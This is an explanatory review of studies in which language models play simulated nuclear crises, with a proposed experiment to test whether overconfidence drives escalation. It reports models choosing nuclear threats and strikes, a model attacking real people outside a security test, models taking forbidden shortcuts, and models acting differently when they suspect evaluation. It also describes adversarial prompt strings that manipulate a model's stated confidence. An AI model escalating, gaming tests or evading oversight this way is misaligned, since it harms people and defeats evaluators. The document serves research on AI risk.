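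Even taken at face value, the gap in nuclear use between Claude and GPT-5.2 is three appearances out of 14. Two models equally prone to nuclear use would differ by at least that much nearly 40% of the time by chance, so the table is poor evidence that good forecasting makes a model more aggressive. Claude threatened cities in 9 of its 14 appearances, which is better evidence that good forecasting is not enough to make a model peaceful.

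### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns, depending on the scenario. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. With deadlines, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200, while Claude's rose only from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without deadlines, but won six of the eight with them.

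In one of those wins, GPT-5.2 and Claude were competing for mineral deposits that would go entirely to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind when turn 15 began. It reasoned that it would have no later turn to recover and that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", so it launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Better calibration would not have prevented the strike, because GPT-5.2 had already recognised that it was about to lose and would get nothing.

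Payne suggests that training on human ratings, which tends to reward harmless-sounding answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that the deadline then overcame. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. The scenarios with deadlines also had more frightening stories. According to one prompt, the side that hesitated faced annihilation, and success required decisive nuclear action. According to another, defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders, and all options had to be considered. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and global standing. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. He reports that GPT-5.2 still de-escalated in early runs of the annihilation scenario without an enforced deadline. This suggests that the story alone was not enough to cause escalation, but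 he doesn't give the number of those runs.

Chupilkin had agents play a game in which they could attack or do nothing. When he told them the game would last exactly ten periods, and changed nothing else, the share of games ending in war rose from 65% to 100%, or all 80 games. Anthropic's Sonnet model went from no wars in 20 games to war in all 20.

Many of the agents explained their attacks by reasoning backwards from period ten, the last. There is no future cooperation to protect at that point, so each side should attack. If both will attack in period ten anyway, restraint in period nine protects nothing, and the same argument applies to every earlier period back to the first, when 60 of the 80 wars began. Chupilkin didn't ask the agents for forecasts, but their argument doesn't depend on overestimating their own strength. In the mineral dispute, by contrast, GPT-5.2 held back until the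 last turn and then attacked because it was losing.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a scenario with no uncertainty about the outcome. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a ten-round contest. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, and the prompt said that launching would win immediately, with no retaliation. Only each side's share of a disputed resource and the language of the prompt varied. The table shows how often four of the models launched in English, in 30 runs of each version.

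| Model | Losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% to 30% | Winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when it would otherwise have lost, which is similar to GPT-5.2's behaviour in the mineral dispute. In this game, however, GPT-5.2 launched even when it was about to win without launching. A launch did win the game, so a model that believed it would win by launching was not overrating its chances. The prompt encouraged launching by stating that the models' leaders expected them to win and by not mentioning civilians.

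The language a model reasoned in also had a large effect on how often it launched. In the winning position, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was in English both times. The model mentioned moral consequences and lost lives more often when it reasoned in Japanese. The stated chance of victory was the same, so something other than the estimate must have changed the decision.

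### Confident leaders caught by surprise

In Payne's study, the strongest support for the overconfidence view comes from individual games. In one, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points with two turns left and needed a lead of 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

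Gemini made a similar mistake in the scenario about the survival of its government. It predicted that its nuclear superiority would deter GPT-5.2, which would fight with conventional forces, and it dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff. But GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. In both games, the leading side was too sure that its opponent would continue to show restraint. German officials discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 in much the same way.

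Under Blainey's theory, the side that was ahead in these games was so optimistic that it had no reason to offer the loser acceptable terms. But it is hard to know what a better forecast would have changed. Across roughly 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, whether it was winning or losing. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. If Claude had predicted its opponent's nuclear threat, it might have responded by making a nuclear threat first.

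On turn 6 of Claude's game against itself, one side wrote that its intellectual approach "may create overconfidence in managing nuclear dynamics" and that it might be giving too little weight to the risks. It threatened the other side's cities on the same turn. The admission may have been routine, because the prompt asked for a self-assessment every turn. Still, if a model can describe its bias and act as before, asking it to consider whether it is overconfident may not be enough to restrain it.

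An accurate assessment of weakness had contributed to escalation a turn earlier. One side was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It wrote that it could not win a purely conventional contest, and the balance of forces supported this. It therefore turned to nuclear threats and won on turn 7, when it threatened cities while its opponent made a lesser threat. A side that had overrated its army might have kept fighting conventionally and lost.

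Claude may have been overconfident about what threats could achieve. It explained some of its threats against cities as ways to make an opponent reconsider, but of the 12 turns on which Claude acted at 450 or above and the game continued, only one led the opponent to de-escalate. Nuclear actions still gained territory, so Claude had reason to use them even when they didn't intimidate the opponent. We can't tell whether Claude expected too much from its threats, because there is no recorded estimate of how likely each one was to work.

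### No estimate of the chance of winning

The models in Payne's game forecast their opponent's next action, not their own chance of winning. GPT-5.2's bias of +43 and Claude's bias of −6 therefore don't show how accurately either model judged its own chances.

The models may have had little room to misjudge their military strength, because the software gave them the balance of forces every turn. They still had to guess how far the opponent would go. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 lost even when it had nuclear superiority, because its opponents did not believe it would use the advantage. A model with an exact count of each side's warheads could still misjudge its chance of winning.

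Payne asks whether models rate their own forecasting ability accurately, but the paper doesn't report a correlation between these ratings and actual forecasting skill. It supports its conclusions about self-awareness mainly with quotations. In one, GPT-5.2 wrote that it can express uncertainty but hasn't turned this into better predictions. The remark is perceptive, since the model kept making the same kind of error, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 rated its ability lower on the turns when its forecasts were worse.

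Payne has put the code and results online, with 90 pieces of data for each turn, so other researchers could look for the correlation. Comparing the three models' averages would reveal little, but each model made at least 180 or so forecasts, so comparing turns within each model would be more useful.

### Rules, prompts and accidents

Payne's scoring gives even a perfectly calibrated model little reason to settle. Under the bargaining condition, accurate opponents can reach a deal because both avoid the losses of war. In this game, fighting wears down both sides' forces but doesn't directly reduce the territory that decides the winner. For a model that cares only about winning, the combined losses from war therefore count for almost nothing, and the bargaining range is close to zero. The models also had no way to sign a binding division of the territory, so a concession gave ground to an opponent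 that kept pushing.

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 behaved as though avoiding nuclear war mattered more than the score reflected. It wrote of avoiding a spiral into nuclear use even as it lost territory. Its defeats reflect a scoring system that gave no credit for avoiding nuclear war, which a real government would value very highly, so they aren't evidence of bad judgment.

Later experiments support the idea that the game's objective affects escalation. In a near-replication described in a War on the Rocks essay, models took peaceful ways out "until we changed the game itself". The essay attributes escalation to the game's objectives, whereas Panda and Reddie attribute it to the models' training texts. The essay acknowledges that its three cases, with a few runs each, are too few to decide between these explanations.

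Alarming language seems to have a smaller effect when there is no game to win. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise each of the nine nuclear-armed states on how to respond to 76 kinds of crisis. In some versions, they added that the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. It had no significant effect on the other five models. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed far more under Payne's deadlines, though the tasks were very different.

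Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, but the actions it had chosen were already drastic. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning (950), one rung below all-out war, and in the other the campaign of several strikes (725), three rungs below. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, on turn 4 of the scenario in which it was prompted to strike first or be destroyed.

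Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended, and no model told its opponent. Opponents tended to take accidents for deliberate aggression. Misjudgment can cause escalation in this way, but the mistake is about the other side's intentions, and a model with perfect knowledge of its own strength could make it just as easily.

The chance of an accident also rose with the model's own rating of the risk of miscalculation, from 5% for a low rating to 15% for a high one. In the same dangerous situation, a model that correctly rated the risk as high was thus three times as likely to have an accident as one that rated it as low.

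### How often models choose nuclear weapons

Payne's most quoted figure, 95%, refers to two different measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to nuclear threats. Payne's paper gives it both as the share of games in which each side signalled a readiness to use nuclear weapons and as the share with tactical nuclear use. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats and use together made up between 8% and 23% of those answers.

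Some of this difference comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. A game lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model used a nuclear weapon in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, it would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games. With two such models playing, at least one would do so in 48% of games. Of roughly 600 actions, Payne counts only 28 at 450 or above that were followed by another turn. By that count, the models acted at this level less than 5% of the time, even though nearly every game reached it. This matters for anyone who puts such a model in charge of a long crisis, because the model would have many chances to make a choice it rarely makes.

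Jensen and colleagues also show why one game per situation is not enough. They put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. On 21% of the escalation questions, GPT-5.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Across all eight models, the five answers were identical only 43% of the time. In Payne's tournament, each pair of models met six times across seven scenarios, so a pair usually played a given scenario at most once. If he had replayed the same games, some might have ended quite differently. This variability undermines conclusions drawn from individual games, though the deadline effect in GPT-5.2 is large enough to hold up despite it.

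### Earlier and later simulations

Researchers were concerned about escalation by language models before these systems existed. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had several models act for invented nations that could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all the models escalated at first and most showed rare jumps to violence or nuclear use, although peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. The same paper describes a 2025 test of twelve newer models in which better reasoning did not reduce the danger. All of these models are now old, but the finding about reasoning is consistent with Payne's result that a model can forecast well and still act aggressively.

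Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, but could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Such a model could hardly have estimated its chances against a particular opponent. The models in Payne's study did form distinct pictures of their opponents, and between 51% and 66% of their forecasts were within 50 points of the actual move, but they still escalated. The two studies' games are too different to measure a trend, but models that are better at telling opponents apart evidently can still escalate.

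Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and menus of actions that students at American universities had used in four simulations, including one about a dispute over Greenland. Instructors had graded the actions by severity. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the students' choices also became more severe. The models still justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, so a model's peaceful explanation is weak evidence that it chose a mild action.

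This rise in severity probably wasn't caused by misjudging an opponent, because each model chose every country's actions for both rounds in response to a single prompt. Unlike the students, the models also weren't told how the first round had ended before choosing second-round actions. Part of the rise may not be escalation. The first-round total includes 18 decisions from a wildfire simulation that had no second round, and disaster relief probably calls for milder actions than a dispute between rival powers. The second-round menus may also have offered harsher options.

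How aggressive a model is in one simulation doesn't reliably predict how aggressive it will be in another. Claude was the most aggressive of Payne's models and GPT-5.2 the most restrained in open-ended games. In Chupilkin's games, Anthropic's Sonnet model was the most peaceful, with 32.5% of its games ending in war across all versions, and GPT-5 the most warlike, with 96.3%. The two researchers used different versions of the models and different rules. Chupilkin's Sonnet could hold back without losing territory until someone attacked, whereas in Payne's game a restrained model could lose a little ground every turn. Rankings changed even within Jensen and colleagues' study, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in crises but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

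None of these simulations shows how a model would advise a real government in a particular crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that such abstract games offer limited insight into real escalation. Its author's research builds on the King's College work but uses detailed scenarios, including a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and draws on exercises with human players. More realistic scenarios should better show which risks a model would notice. To find out whether overconfidence leads it to take those risks, researchers would also have to record the model's estimate of its chances of winning.

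## How to test whether miscalibration causes escalation

Nobody appears to have changed a language model's confidence in winning while holding everything else fixed, then measured whether it attacks more often. Without that experiment, a correlation between confidence and attacks is hard to interpret, because an alarming prompt could increase both. Most parts of this experiment already exist in studies that had other aims, so the proposal largely combines them.

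Two agents would dispute a territory worth 100 points. A referee would offer one of them a share. That agent could accept, leaving the rest to its opponent, or refuse and fight a simulated war for the whole territory. Each side would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever won. The referee would enforce any settlement, so fear of a broken promise couldn't explain an attack.

### Finding the true odds

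The researchers would first make each pair of agents fight many wars without the option to settle, with each agent playing each side of the map equally often. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, have already done this for other games on a platform run by the data-science site Kaggle. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, with each model playing white in half of them, and 20,000 hands of poker. The models played every poker deal twice, swapping cards the second time, to reduce the effect of luck.

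A rating system turns such results into odds. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength γ, and the chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

γ*ᵢ* / (γ*ᵢ* + γ*ⱼ*).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, put the same strengths on another scale, on which a player's rating is 400 log₁₀ γ. If a player's rating is *D* points above its opponent's, its chance of winning is

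1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A rating gap of 100 points implies an expected score of 64%, a gap of 200 implies 76% and a gap of 400 implies 91%. In Game Arena's chess ratings, Gemini 3 Pro had 1,325 points and GPT-5.2 had 933, so Gemini would be expected to score about 91% against it. That score counts a draw as half a win, so it equals the chance of winning only if draws are impossible. The simulated war should therefore always have a winner.

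Estimating a model's chance of winning takes more games than finding out which model is stronger. A model that wins 32 of 40 games is almost certainly the stronger one, but its true chance of winning could be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) saved about 62% of the games on the same platform by scheduling fewer matches once it was clear which of two models was stronger. A calibration test couldn't stop that early, because after those 40 games, a model that put its chance at 90% could still be exactly right or 25 points too high.

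A single rating can also be badly wrong about a particular opponent, as KataGo's defeats showed. The researchers should therefore compare the rating's prediction for each pairing with the actual results, and use the results if the two disagree.

A scripted opponent would simplify the test because its strength doesn't change. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) rated language models against a chess engine with adjustable strength, usually over 30 games at each setting. By their formula, 30 games against an equally strong engine give a standard error of about 63 Elo points, or 9 percentage points in the chance of winning.

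### Asking for the odds in private

Before each decision, the agent would answer three questions in private.

- What is your chance of winning if you fight now?
- How likely is each of the opponent's possible next moves?
- What is the smallest share you would accept instead of fighting?

The Brier score rewards honest answers to the first two questions. For the third, the referee would sometimes draw an offer at random, accept it for the agent if it met the agent's stated minimum, and otherwise start a war. Suppose the agent expects 50 points from war. Its best answer is 50, because if it says 60 it may end up fighting when it could have had 55, and if it says 40 it may have to accept 45.

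The stated minimum also shows how much of a decision comes from confidence. An agent that gives itself a 60% chance of winning expects 60 − 10 = 50 points from war. If it won't accept less than 70, the extra 20 comes from something other than its estimate, such as a desire to win for its own sake.

These rules encourage honesty only in an agent that tries to score points, so the prompt has to make points the goal. Game Arena's poker prompt similarly tells models to maximise their expected winnings, because a model might otherwise play safe to protect its chips. Forecasts should be worth far fewer points than the war, so that a model can't raise its total score by losing on purpose.

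Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) show in *MafiaScope* how to question agents without interrupting the game. Their agents played Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players. After every public message, the software put questions to a copy of each agent's conversation, and the playing agent never saw the questions or the answers. In one batch of 30 games, the copy's top suspect matched the agent's next vote 86% of the time, compared with 24% for random guessing. A copy's answers can therefore help predict what the playing agent will do.

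A single answer from one copy is unreliable, though. When Karpov and colleagues put the same question to five copies at each of nine moments, 47% of the pairs of answers disagreed. The new experiment should therefore average the estimates of several copies. It should also test the questions in complete games. In the Regent Chess study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable answer 89% of the time when it saw a single position, but only 61% of the time during real games.

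### Changing only the confidence

This part of the design is untested. A language model normally starts a conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can give it a written record of past wars. They would tell each agent with a real 50% chance of winning that it had won 14 of its last 20 wars against this opponent, or 6, or the true number. The rest of the prompt would stay the same, and the opponent would not see the record.

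The two false records test whether confidence causes attacks, since they change what agents believe about their strength without changing the strength itself. The true record tests whether an overconfident agent attacks less once it knows its results. Researchers who would rather not invent games could build each false record from 20 real ones. An agent that has won 50 of 100 games has enough wins and losses for either record.

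The test works only if the record changes the agent's estimate. Suppose the average estimate is 45% after the discouraging record and 65% after the encouraging one, and the share of agents that attack rises from 40% to 50%. Each 10-point increase in confidence then raises the attack rate by 5 points. If the estimates hardly move, as happened when GPT-4.1 kept failing at its programming contracts, an unchanged attack rate doesn't show whether confidence affects the decision to attack.

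A list of defeats could also affect the decision in other ways. It might make the opponent seem more aggressive, which would show up in the agent's forecasts of the opponent's next move. It might make the agent timid in general, so another group should read an equally discouraging record from an unrelated task, such as translation. And an agent that thinks it is weak may fight differently, which would change its real odds. Researchers could check this by forcing some agents in each group to fight and comparing the groups' win rates.

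### Offering a settlement

An agent that cares only about points should attack when its expected gain from war (100 times its estimated chance of winning, minus 10) is greater than the offer. The table shows what such an agent would do at three offers if the records moved its estimate to 45% or 65%.

| Offer | Estimate needed to attack | After the discouraging record (45%) | After the encouraging record (65%) |
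|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 30% | Attacks | Attacks |
| 45 | above 55% | Accepts | Attacks |
| 70 | above 80% | Accepts | Accepts |

The record should therefore matter most at the middle offer, where the encouraged agent gives up 45 points for a war that is really worth 40. If attacks rise just as much at an offer of 70, the record has probably made the agent bolder without making it expect more from war. Real agents will be less consistent than those in the table, so the test would compare attack rates.

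The referee makes the offer because a generous offer from the opponent might suggest weakness and change the agent's estimate in ways the researchers didn't control. Once the simple version works, they could let the opponent make the offers and let the war run for many turns, recording the most violent action each side takes.

### Varying deadlines and ways to back down

Half of the agents would learn that the war ends after ten turns, and the other half only that it ends at some point. Every war would actually stop after ten turns. Chupilkin's attack-or-restrain games used this method, so only the agents' knowledge of the deadline differed. Separately, half of the agents could leave a losing war with 20 points, while the others would leave with nothing. Combining the two deadline conditions and the two exit conditions with the two false records gives eight versions of the same crisis. All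 eight would have the same territory at stake and the same story, whereas the story varied in Payne's games.

Chupilkin changed one feature at a time. Adding a third agent, for example, raised the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 81%. This method isolates the effect of each feature, but can't show whether one feature changes the effect of another. A deadline might make confidence irrelevant if losing agents attack on the last turn whatever they think of their chances.

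An exit makes it less risky to start a war as well as easier to end one. The researchers should count refusals to settle separately from escalation during the war, since an exit might increase refusals and reduce escalation. They would also need a new set of forced wars for each version of the rules, because a deadline can change who wins.

Existing platforms could run most of this. Game Arena's code is public, and its later ten-game suite includes a bargaining game with hidden information in which both players can gain. But, as *Confident at the moment of action* points out, Game Arena's chess, poker and Werewolf rankings use only the results of games, not what the players believed. Researchers would have to add the private questions, the records and the referee's offers. MafiaScope's code for asking private questions is also public.

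### How many games it would take

Suppose an agent says it has a 60% chance of winning and the researchers want to know whether its real chance is 50%. The number of games they need is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² = 196.

The 0.1 is the 10-point gap to be detected, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a single game with even odds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With 21 games, the size of Payne's whole tournament, the standard error of a 50% win rate is √(0.25/21), or about 11 points, so the true rate could be as low as 30% or as high as 70%.

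Comparing the attack rates of two groups takes more decisions, because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a 10-point difference requires 392 decisions in each group, or 784 in total. The same 784 can also test the effects of the deadline and the exit, because each feature is present in half of them. Testing whether a deadline changes the effect of confidence by 10 points would take four times as many, or 3,136. This requires less computation than it may seem, because an agent can accept or refuse an offer in a single reply, and only the forced wars have to run to the end.

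All these figures assume independent observations. If an agent makes 16 decisions in one war and they correlate at 0.3, they provide about as much information as three independent decisions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues dealt with this in poker by calculating their margins of error from 100-hand sessions instead of single hands. The totals are also for one model, and a second model would need its own.

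### Whether the stated odds can be trusted

Small changes in wording can change a model's answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate confidence estimates, found that changing the request for confidence affected stated confidence more than changing the request for an answer did, and that smaller models were less consistent. Reading probabilities directly from the model doesn't avoid the problem. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the probability that five models gave to their own answers. The average was 15% or 73%, depending on the text placed before the same answer.

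The new experiment should therefore use several wordings, including a question about the opponent's chance of winning. The agent's estimates of its own chance and its opponent's should add up to 100%. Wording affects the measurement of overconfidence more than the comparison between the groups with encouraging and discouraging records, because a wording that adds 10 points to every estimate doesn't change the difference between the groups.

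Asking for an estimate could itself make an agent more careful. Karpov and colleagues tested for such effects by running 120 games with questions and 120 without. The Mafia side won 84 games with questions and 89 without, but given the margin of error, the questions could have lowered its win rate by up to 15 percentage points or raised it by up to 7. They also questioned only copies of the agents, not the agents playing the game. The new experiment could question the acting agent in a third of games, a copy in another third, and neither in the rest.

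An agent might overstate its chance of winning if it suspects that its opponent can see its estimate. The prompt should state that the estimates are private, and in some games the researchers could make them public to see how much they rise. The researchers can also compare each estimate with the minimum share the agent would accept. An agent that claims an 80% chance of winning but would settle for 40 points probably doesn't believe its claim.

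Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model playing a general may give the estimate it thinks a general would give. Rerunning the game as a contract dispute between two companies, with identical points, would show how much the results depend on the military setting. The researchers could also ask a copy of the model to drop the role and estimate the odds as an outside observer. But a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect the beliefs that guide its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people outside the test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends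 treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks the situation is simulated. By the same reasoning, researchers shouldn't discard an attack because the agent wrote that it was only a game.

An opponent that learns would make the measured odds out of date, so the first round should use a scripted opponent, and the second a fixed version of a language model with its memory cleared before every war. If the agent's win rate is the same in early and late games, the odds have probably held steady. An opponent that studies the agent's past play would be closer to a real rival, but it makes sense to add one only after this check succeeds.

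### Models that suspect a test

Many current models will realise that a simulated war is an experiment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Discarding every run in which a model suspects a test is therefore impractical, because at that rate only about 31 of 784 decisions would remain. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised one, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguished internally between tests and real use.

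Some models change their behaviour more than others when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) added one line telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test in a single environment.

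A model's behaviour may depend more on what it thinks a test is for than on whether it suspects it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its safety score. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved the score substantially, in opposite directions. All six models they studied also did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so we can't assume that models always behave best when tested.

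The war experiment could use the same method. Some agents would be told the experiment measures strategic skill, others that it measures restraint, and the rest would get no explanation. The overall attack rate might differ greatly between these groups, but the important question is whether the encouraging record raises attacks by a similar amount in each. If it raises them only among agents told that the experiment measures strategic skill, the result may not apply outside the laboratory.

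Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could also check whether an agent in the war experiment accepts settlements partly because it suspects a test. They could suppress internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, though this might affect other behaviour too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed such features in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then mentioned less often that it was being tested and misbehaved more.

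More realistic prompts would also help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI researchers, describes a method that starts tests from real conversations with the identifying details removed. This method could work for a version of the test about commercial negotiations, but there are no comparable records of models deciding whether to start a war.

### Which results would support each view

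The views about escalation lead to different predictions as long as some pairings are unequal. An agent with a real 70% chance of winning expects 60 points from war, so it should refuse an offer of 45 even if it judges its strength perfectly.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The encouraging record increases attacks, mostly at middling offers, and the true record reduces them among overconfident agents | Overconfidence causes escalation |
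| The records change the estimates but not the attacks, while deadlines or exits change the attacks at the same estimate | Escalation has other causes |
| The true record makes the estimates accurate, but strong agents still attack and underconfident ones attack more | Accurate self-assessment is no safeguard |
| The records don't change the estimates | None of the views, because the manipulation failed |

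More than one of the first three results could occur at once, so their sizes matter. Suppose agents overestimate their chances by 15 percentage points on average, and each 10 points of confidence adds 5 points to the attack rate. Correcting the error would lower the attack rate by about 7.5 points. If a deadline adds 30 points, overconfidence is a cause of escalation, but a much smaller one than the deadline.

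The researchers should decide in advance how small an effect would count against the overconfidence view. With 784 decisions, the margin of error on the difference between the two records is about 7 points either way. A measured difference of 1 point would therefore make a true effect of 10 points unlikely, but 5 points would still be possible. The Regent Chess study set out four expectations before any model played, along with the results that would refute them. It could not score one of them because it lacked the question needed to test it. A trial run of a few dozen games could catch a gap like that before the main experiment.

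## What follows for the use of AI agents in conflicts

The American military already uses AI to plan attacks. Its main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A Pentagon official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven in that campaign (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). In June, President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

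In these uses, AI advises the people who decide. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*) that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models already shape human strategists' discussions. Elsewhere, an agent goes from advising to acting when it breaks into an enemy's network instead of just listing its weak points, or when it can accept an offer in a negotiation instead of just drafting one.

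If nobody has time to question an AI system's advice, that advice can in effect become action. An officer who approves nearly every suggestion passes on nearly all of the system's mistakes. Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days means one about every four minutes, day and night, although many people were working in parallel. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would shorten the process further. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

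### Acting when confidence passes a threshold

One way to limit an agent is to let it act alone only when it estimates at least an 80% chance of success. If success gains 1 and failure loses 4, as in the earlier example, a calibrated agent breaks even when it estimates 80%. An agent that estimates 80% but succeeds only 60% of the time loses an average of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 per action. Each percentage point of overconfidence adds 0.05 to the average loss per action.

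Armies already use confidence levels in this way. Israel's Lavender system searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that its use reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. Commanders can choose a confidence threshold carefully and still get bad results if the system's confidence is wrong.

An agent can also act when it should not without being overconfident on average. Suppose every action has a real 70% chance of success, but the agent rates half of them at 60% and half at 80%, roughly at random. Its average estimate is right, but only the actions it rates at 80% pass the threshold, and it loses an average of 0.5 on each of those. Developers therefore need to check the estimates that would trigger action, not just the average, before they deploy an agent.

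Checking whether an agent reaches the required 80% success rate takes a record of results. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a shortfall, it takes about 36 actions to distinguish a real success rate of 60% from 80%. Distinguishing 75% from 80% takes about 530, and an agent with a 75% success rate would still lose an average of 0.25 per action. A targeting system could produce that many results in days, if someone checked what each strike had hit. Decisions to start a war will never produce that many, and nuclear use is rarer still. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) note in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* that forecasters lack the cases they would need to calibrate themselves. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate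 was four million times the lowest.

Letting an agent act when its confidence passes a threshold is therefore reasonable for frequent actions if people can check the results and a mistake would do limited harm, but not for starting or escalating a war.

### When the opponent changes or interferes

Even a long record of an agent's estimates and results can be a poor guide if the opponent changes. Suppose an agent wins only 60% of the contests in which it puts its chance of winning at 80%, all against one opponent, so its developers subtract 20 points from its estimates. Against a weaker opponent, the agent might win 90% of the contests it rates at 80%, and the correction would make it pass up good opportunities. Against an opponent that had practised on a copy of the agent, as the programs that beat KataGo did, it might win 10%, and the corrected estimate of 60% would still be far too high.

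A rival that knows the threshold can also set traps. It could make a position look weak enough to push the agent's estimate above 80%, then attack from a direction the agent hadn't considered. The original record would contain few such traps because the rival had no reason to set them before the agent began acting on its estimates.

Attackers can shift stated confidence more directly by changing the text a model reads. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested this on question sets that included medical and general knowledge questions. Some attacks replaced words with synonyms or added common typing errors, keeping the changes that lowered the model's confidence most. Others added a string of words to the model's standing instructions. A program started with random words about uncertainty, kept the strings that lowered confidence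 most, and recombined them over many generations. The program needed only the model's answers, not access to its internal workings, and the resulting string could lower confidence on many questions.

The attacks cut average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answers as well. A 30% cut would lower an estimate of 95% to about 66%, so an agent that needed 80% confidence before acting would do nothing. An enemy could use this to keep an automated defence from responding to a strike. Most of the protections that Obadinma and Zhu tried against the attacks either didn't help or made matters worse.

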